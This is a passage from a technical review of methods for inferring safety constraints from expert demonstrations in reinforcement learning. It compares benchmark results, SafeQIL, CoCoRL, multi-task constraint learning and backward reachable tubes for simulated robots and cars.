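| GAIL version | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 42 | 14 | 19 |
| Binary classifier | 47 | 0 | 58 | 0 | 84 | 33 | 33 |
| Anwar and colleagues | 40 | 0 | 73 | 19 | 88 | 31 | 41 |
| VICRL | 0 | 2 | 39 | 7 | 59 | 24 | 31 |

No method was reliably safe. The GAIL version had the lowest violation rates on the highway, but its average rewards there were −19.3 and −17.0, compared with −0.9 and 4.6 for VICRL, so it avoided violations mostly by driving badly. Anwar and colleagues' method violated the constraint in 40% of runs on HalfCheetah, even though the constraint was the same kind of wall as in their own experiment. However, they had measured violations per step, while the benchmark counts any run with at least one violation. When the highway agents had to learn both limits together,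 rewards fell considerably and violation rates stayed about the same.

Liu and colleagues also tested demonstrations that broke the rules, which the greedy method can't tolerate. In HalfCheetah, 20%, 50% or 80% of the expert trajectories contained a violation. Performance declined as this percentage rose, but Anwar and colleagues' method was the most robust of the four and dropped sharply only at 80%. The gradient explains some of this tolerance. If the expert enters a forbidden place in 20% of runs and the policy enters it in every run, $e-p$ is −0.8 and the classifier still learns to discourage it. But once the policy enters it less often than the expert, the gradient becomes positive and the classifier starts to permit it again.

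### Learning from people at a keyboard

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) tested these methods on human demonstrations. People used a keyboard to control simulated robots in four tasks. For each task, each method learned from 40 of these runs, none of which broke a safety rule.

Papadopoulos and Vouros argue that multiplying feasibilities along a trajectory is too strict, because one doubtful step can make the whole trajectory count as infeasible, leaving the agent no credit for returning to safety. Their method, SafeQIL, scores individual steps instead. A second network estimates how likely each state is to appear in the demonstrations, and the agent receives the task reward in familiar states and a penalty in unfamiliar ones. SafeQIL also discourages the agent from valuing an action in an unfamiliar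 state more highly than the expert's action in a similar familiar state. It does not produce an explicit constraint that people could inspect or transfer to another robot.

Each cell below gives average reward, then average safety cost. ICRL here means Anwar and colleagues' method, and its figures come from whichever of two configurations had the lower safety cost.

| Task | Unconstrained | ICRL | VICRL | SafeQIL | People |
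|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 27.5 / 49.2 | −0.5 / 42.8 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle within boundaries | 58.8 / 392.2 | 8.2 / 34.1 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press buttons | 19.5 / 299.3 | −15.8 / 145.9 | −14.1 / 34.7 | −3.8 / 70.1 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push an object | 1.5 / 245.4 | 1.2 / 178.8 | −9.1 / 55.8 | −0.6 / 57.2 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL had a lower average cost than ICRL on every task. VICRL had a lower cost than SafeQIL on three of them, but on the last two it largely failed at the task. These averages come from only three training runs, and some results varied widely, such as SafeQIL's cost for pressing buttons, which was 70 with a standard deviation of 73. The people more clearly outperformed the algorithms, earning more reward than SafeQIL with zero cost on three of the four tasks.

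### Is a separate constraint necessary?

The loop adjusts the cost function, the multiplier $\lambda$ and the policy, each of which depends on the other two. In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth argue that the multiplier is often unnecessary. The policy is trained only on $r-\lambda c$. If the set of possible cost functions includes every non-negative multiple of each of its members, then $\lambda c$ is also in the set, so the learner can look for it directly. It trains a policy on $r-c$ with ordinary RL and adjusts $c$ until the policy behaves like the expert, which is IRL with part of the reward already known.

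A classifier with outputs between 0 and 1 doesn't qualify, because its costs can't exceed 1. Hugessen and colleagues therefore used a network without an upper limit and penalised any cost it assigned to the expert's states. They added two changes to stabilise training and tested their method on the benchmark's five robots. It earned significantly more reward than Anwar and colleagues' method on all four summary statistics and had significantly fewer violations on three of the four. They don't claim that IRL is strictly better, because the two implementations also used different algorithms to train the policy and results varied widely between runs.

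Yue and colleagues agree that a penalty is easier to learn than a constraint. Their upper bound on the number of samples needed is larger for a constraint by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Ignoring constants, this factor is 10,000 at $\gamma=0.99$, although comparing upper bounds doesn't show how large the gap is in practice. The extra samples are used to estimate which actions would have earned more than the expert's.

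They object that a penalty may become too small in a new environment, as in the two-path example, but they added the old penalty to the new reward unchanged. Hugessen and colleagues propose reusing the learned function as a constraint, with a new multiplier that can grow until the agent complies. A penalty of 1.5 would then be enough to identify the dangerous path, whatever the new rewards. This works only if the function is close to zero everywhere that is safe, because a growing multiplier also magnifies the function's errors.

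Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) make a more basic objection in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. They prove that for some constrained problems, every reward function that explains the expert's behaviour also has unsafe optimal policies. This is because the best policy under a soft constraint may have to be random, while an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy.

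The bridges illustrate this if the expert may cross the lower one in up to 5% of runs. With rewards of 10 for the lower route and 9 for the upper, the best policy uses the lower bridge in exactly 5% of runs. Only a penalty of 1 makes this mixture optimal, because the routes then tie. But always taking the lower bridge is then optimal too, even though it breaks the 5% limit. A hard constraint avoids the problem because removing the forbidden actions leaves an ordinary MDP. A reward for randomness like the one in the maximum entropy model, which Hugessen and colleagues use, also works because it leaves only one optimal policy.

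Lindner and colleagues also prove that sometimes no single penalty can explain experts on two different tasks, even when both experts obey the same constraint and their rewards are known. Suppose that on a second errand the upper route earns only 7, and the expert again takes the lower bridge in one run in twenty. The routes now tie only if the penalty is 3, whereas on the first errand they tied only if it was 1, so no single penalty explains both experts.

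In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) replied to an earlier version of this argument that the second result does not apply to their method because it scales the shared constraint separately for each task. The lower bridge has a cost of 1 on both errands, with a multiplier of 1 for the first and 3 for the second. Their training procedure also deals with the tie. It raises the multiplier after each policy that breaks the limit, lowers it after each policy that stays within the limit, and returns an even mixture of all the policies it trained. On the bridges, about one in twenty of those policies would take the lower route. Hugessen and colleagues can leave out the multiplier when learning from a single task, but they need it when the constraint must also be used for another task.

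## Checking the learned constraint before reusing it

An error in a learned constraint can go unnoticed until someone reuses the constraint. If a method wrongly forbids the distant third bridge, the error does no harm on the original errand, because the expert had no reason to go that way. But on an errand that starts beside the third bridge, it forces the agent to take an unnecessary detour.

### Does the constraint forbid too much?

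Kim and colleagues reduce such errors by learning one constraint from several tasks. The tasks share an environment and a constraint, but each has its own known reward and its own expert. Training alternates between two steps:

1. For each task, train a policy to earn as much reward as it can under the current constraint.
2. Among the candidate constraints that every expert satisfies, choose the one that most raises the cost of the trained policies relative to the experts, added up over all the tasks.

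When all the demonstrations come from a single task, the learner gains by forbidding everything the expert didn't use. Adding tasks helps because a harmless place that one expert never visited often lies on another expert's route, so forbidding it would contradict a demonstration.

Kim and colleagues tested this with the simulated Ant robot in a maze. Each of the ten tasks had a different goal on the right and two possible starting points on the left. The robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside one had a cost of 1. The learner had the experts' trajectories but no access to the true walls.

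A network trained on one task's data learned spurious walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Training ten separate networks and taking the average or maximum of their outputs also failed. A single network trained on all ten tasks roughly recovered the maze.

The policies matched the experts' reward and violations on all ten tasks after one round of training, well before the learned walls resembled the real ones. Good behaviour on the training tasks is therefore weak evidence that the constraint is right. In a separate test, Kim and colleagues added random noise to the experts' actions. The method no longer recovered the exact constraint, but the policy it trained earned more reward than the noisy expert and was just as safe.

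A learned constraint carries over to new tasks under either of two conditions. The stricter one allows the constraint to be recovered exactly. If we describe each policy by how often it uses each state-action pair, the policy is a point in a space with one dimension per pair. A policy's total cost is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so a flat boundary separates the safe policies from the unsafe ones. In a plane, this boundary is a line, which two points on it determine, and a space with more dimensions needs correspondingly more points.

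Exact recovery therefore needs as many distinct, optimal experts as there are state-action pairs. No expert's policy may be a mixture of the others' policies, and the constraint must reduce the reward each expert can obtain, because otherwise their policies would not lie on the boundary. A 9 by 9 grid with eight directions of movement would need 648 such experts.

The weaker condition asks only for safety on average, over new tasks drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks. The required number of tasks $K$ grows as

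$$K \gtrsim \log\!\left(\frac{|\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}\right)\frac{(2T)^2}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of candidate constraints and $T$ is the number of steps in a run. With this many tasks, the learner can estimate the average gap between the trained policies' cost and the experts' cost to within $\epsilon$ for every candidate, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, runs last 100 steps, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $\epsilon$ is 10, on a scale where the gap could be as large as 200. The formula then gives about 3,960 tasks, up to a constant factor that the proof leaves open. A million candidates would raise this only to about 6,700, but halving the permitted error would quadruple it.

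Ten tasks were enough for the maze, so the formula may be very pessimistic. But an average over tasks can hide a rare task on which the agent is dangerous.

### Will it hold for another machine?

Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s². It needs 25 metres to stop, so a competent driver never gets closer than that at that speed. The demonstrations therefore contain no car travelling at 20 m/s ten metres from the wall, and no car inside the wall. The data don't show which of these states is forbidden and which only makes a crash inevitable.

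Control engineers call the states that violate the constraint the failure set. The backward reachable tube contains those states plus every state from which the machine can no longer reliably avoid failure. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that constraint learning recovers the tube under ideal conditions.

The proof begins by comparing an expert who avoids the failure set with one who avoids the whole tube. Entering the tube leads to failure, so the first expert must also stay out of it. The tube contains the failure set, so the second expert avoids both. The two rules therefore have the same optimal policies, so we can't tell from optimal demonstrations which rule the expert was trying to follow.

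Now consider the first round of training, when the learner has no constraint yet. A maximum entropy policy visits every state with some probability. The best possible classifier for telling the learner's states from the expert's assigns each state $s$ the cost

$$\hat{c}(s)=\ln\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)},$$

where $\rho(s)$ is how often each of them visits $s$. This cost is infinite wherever the expert never goes and finite everywhere else. If the expert visits every state outside the tube, the forbidden set is exactly the tube.

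Qadri and colleagues justify this demanding assumption by supposing that the expert acts somewhat randomly, but they acknowledge that full coverage is hard to guarantee in practice. Any safe state that the expert misses also gets an infinite cost. Demonstrations of many tasks make such gaps less likely, as they did in the maze. The proof also treats entering the tube as certain failure, although the tube is defined for the worst possible disturbance, such as a gust of wind at the wrong moment. In calmer conditions, an expert might pass through part of the tube unharmed.

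Qadri and colleagues tested how closely an imperfect learner approaches this ideal by simulating a car driving around a circular obstacle. An agile version could change its speed and heading about twice as much as a sluggish version. They trained experts that were given the obstacle's location, collected about 200 demonstrations for each version from varied starting points and goals, and ran Kim and colleagues' multi-task method on the demonstrations. They also calculated each car's true tube numerically.

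Both cars faced the same obstacle, but the sluggish car had the larger tube, and the method learned a larger forbidden region for it. For the agile car, the tube and the obstacle nearly coincided. Qadri and colleagues suggest that the distinction between the two had gone unnoticed because earlier experiments mostly used agile systems. They attribute the remaining errors to parts of the space that the demonstrations barely covered.

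The following predictions about transferred constraints were not tested by training policies. Moving a constraint from a sluggish machine to an agile one should make the agile one over-cautious. A truck that brakes at only 4 m/s² needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s, and a car that inherited its constraint would have to keep that distance even if it could stop in 25 metres. A machine that can stop almost instantly yields a constraint close to the failure set itself. A sluggish machine can train under that constraint without any loss and learn its own stopping distance.

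Qadri and colleagues also expect over-caution when the constraint for a moderately agile machine, such as a car, is applied to a sluggish one, such as a truck. This doesn't seem to follow from their argument, which assumes that the more agile machine's tube lies inside the sluggish machine's tube. A truck that stays out of its own tube also stays out of the car's, so the car's constraint rules out nothing that the truck could do safely. The truck does have to plan ahead, because a warning given only when it entered the car's tube would come too late.

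These results are compatible with the successful transfer from Ant to a point robot, where the constraint depended only on position. A network that receives only coordinates can't represent a rule such as "too fast to stop", so it can't learn most of the limits specific to one robot's body. It could still learn a margin in front of the wall if the experts always kept one.

Qadri and colleagues likewise suggest learning constraints from features that do not depend on how the machine moves, provided the new machine can match the expert's behaviour in those features. Another proposal is to collect demonstrations from several different machines and forbid only the states that all of their learned constraints forbid. For the car and the truck, this would forbid only the car's tube. Narrowing the constraint to the wall itself would require demonstrations from at least one machine that can stop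 almost at once.

On the original machine, learning the tube helps because it marks the point at which the agent must already have started braking, which should make a safe policy quicker to find. Numerical methods for calculating a tube normally require the failure set in advance, whereas constraint learning needs only safe demonstrations.

### What if nobody knows the demonstrators' goals?

The multi-task method needs the reward for every task, which is rarely available when the demonstrators are people. Scobee and Sastry could estimate their volunteers' walking preferences only because they had recordings made without the obstacle. Lindner and colleagues developed Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), which needs no rewards. It requires only that the demonstrators share constraints and satisfy them on average.

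CoCoRL describes each demonstrator by a short list of averages, called features. Suppose one driver exceeds the speed limit in 10% of time steps and follows other cars too closely in 4%, while another does so in 2% and 12%. Choosing between their two policies by tossing a coin would give averages of 6% and 8%. If the costs are weighted sums of the features, this mixture respects every limit that both drivers respect, whatever the limits are. The same holds for any other policy with the same averages. With $k$ demonstrators, the method counts a policy as safe if its list of features $F$ is a weighted average of the demonstrators' lists $F_1,\dots,F_k$:

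$$F = w_1F_1 + w_2F_2 + \dots + w_kF_k,$$

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The policies that pass this test form the convex hull of the demonstrations, which for points on a sheet of paper is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Each flat side of the hull becomes one limit, and ordinary constrained reinforcement learning then finds the best policy within those limits for any new reward.

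The hull can exclude safe behavior. A driver who never speeds and never follows too closely would fall outside the hull of the two drivers above, because the method doesn't include the information that less speeding is safer. Someone would have to demonstrate such driving or build that information into the method.

Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL at a simulated four-way intersection, using artificial drivers with different destinations and preferences. The true constraints limited speeding and close following to 20% of steps each, leaving the road to 10%, and collisions to 5%. Every policy CoCoRL found within the hull was safe, and with about 200 demonstrations the policies also earned high rewards. When the optimiser found no policy inside the hull, the car used a default controller that stopped before the intersection and earned no reward. Policies based on inverse reinforcement learning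 usually avoided crashes but broke the limits on speeding and close following.

CoCoRL also remained safe in two transfer tests. In one, the demonstrators only turned left or right, and the new task was to go straight. In the other, the surrounding traffic changed from defensive to aggressive drivers. An idealised imitator, which could only pick the best of the demonstrated policies, did better than CoCoRL under the original conditions, but it did much worse at going straight and became unsafe in the aggressive traffic.

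Going straight was possible because Lindner and colleagues built the hull from only four features, one for each hazard. If they had included a feature for reaching the exit straight ahead, every demonstration, and therefore every mixture of them, would have scored zero on it. The knowledge that the direction of travel was irrelevant to safety thus came from the choice of features. Lindner and colleagues say that the method can also work with all the features, but then needs more demonstrations and more variety among them.

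Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL forces the learner to replay earlier expert behaviour, so it can't generalise meaningfully and may perform very badly on a new task. At the intersection, however, the car took a route that nobody had demonstrated, so the objection is too strong when the features are well chosen. It does hold for anything whose features differ from those in the demonstrations.

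Lindner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no set of policies larger than the hull is guaranteed to be safe. For any policy outside the hull, some costs and limits fit all the demonstrations but make that policy unsafe. Kim and colleagues' method can go further because it assumes known rewards and a restricted class of possible constraints. If either assumption is wrong, the method loses its guarantee.

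CoCoRL's guarantee concerns averages, which the method must estimate from repeated runs by each demonstrator. A driver's only recorded trip might have been unusually quiet or unusually bad. Lindner and colleagues describe a smaller hull that allows for this uncertainty, but it can be empty if there are too few recordings.

### Are there enough demonstrations?

An engineer needs a way to tell whether a learned constraint is strict because the environment is dangerous or because the data are limited. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that lets the user set a confidence level, such as 90%. The method is designed to learn a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability.

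A neural network compares each trajectory with the demonstrations and outputs a probability distribution over the trajectory's feasibility. Earlier methods would use the mean of this distribution. The confidence-aware method uses a lower value, which the true feasibility should exceed with the chosen probability. If the evidence amounts to nine counts in favour of a trajectory and one against, the mean feasibility is 0.90, but at 90% confidence the method would use about 0.77. With 90 counts in favour and 10 against, the mean is the same, but the cautious value rises to about 0.86. More data therefore loosen the constraint at the same confidence level.

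The engineer can test whether the demonstrations are sufficient by training a policy under the cautious constraint and checking its reward. If the reward is too low, the engineer collects more demonstrations and repeats the test. The test can mislead because low reward may also come from poor training or from a true constraint that makes the desired reward unattainable.

Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues ran the method on the benchmark's five robots, with random noise added to their movements. At 70% confidence, the violation rate fell below 30% on every robot except the pendulum, on which all the methods performed poorly. On the walking robot at 80% confidence, the rate fell below 20% with 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations, and the reward rose with the number of demonstrations. Raising the confidence level reduced both violations and reward.

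The match between confidence and violations is encouraging, but confidence doesn't measure how often violations will occur. A constraint with a 30% chance of being too loose could lead to violations in every run or in none. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee zero violations. The method is also slow because it compares every new trajectory with every demonstration.

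When the data are insufficient, *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) offers a way to choose the start and goal of the next demonstration so that the expert's path should reveal the most about the constraint. The method estimates the boundary of the forbidden region, and its uncertainty, from the places where earlier paths touched it. It then finds the most uncertain point on a plausible boundary and chooses a start and goal whose shortest safe route should bend tightly around that point.

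In simulations of a wheeled robot avoiding three obstacle shapes, this approach classified 99.6% to 100% of test points correctly, compared with 94.9% to 99.1% when starts and goals were chosen randomly. For a simulated quadcopter, it classified 99.2% correctly, compared with 94.2% for random choices. The improvement on the wheeled robot was mainly near the obstacles' edges, where an error is most likely to matter. Qiu and colleagues also reported more accurate constraints for a physical robot arm, but didn't give a percentage.

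An optimiser produced all of these demonstrations, including the ones the arm carried out, so the tests do not show how well people would respond to such requests. The requests might also be dangerous, because the method's standard settings accept some starting points with an estimated 55% chance of being safe, and others with only 30%. These starting points are harmless in a simulator, but it would be unsafe to ask a person to use them near a real hazard.

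Zhang and colleagues infer constraints from existing safe demonstrations. They first learn a model of how the machine moves near the demonstrated paths. They then use the model to generate slightly different trajectories that would have earned more reward, so no machine has to carry out the risky alternatives. The learner treats these trajectories as evidence of what the expert was avoiding. They report safer behaviour and more efficient use of data than earlier methods that learn from fixed recordings. However, the inference depends on the learned model. If the model wrongly predicts that a car could have taken a bend faster, the learner may mistake a limit of the tyres for a prohibition. That mistake would do little harm on the same car, but it could make a car with better tyres needlessly slow.

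More data can't correct a wrong assumption about what the demonstrators wanted. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* addresses this problem. If a learner assumed that a courier and a tourist both wanted only to arrive quickly, each new recording of the tourist's detour past a viewpoint would make the direct route look more dangerous.
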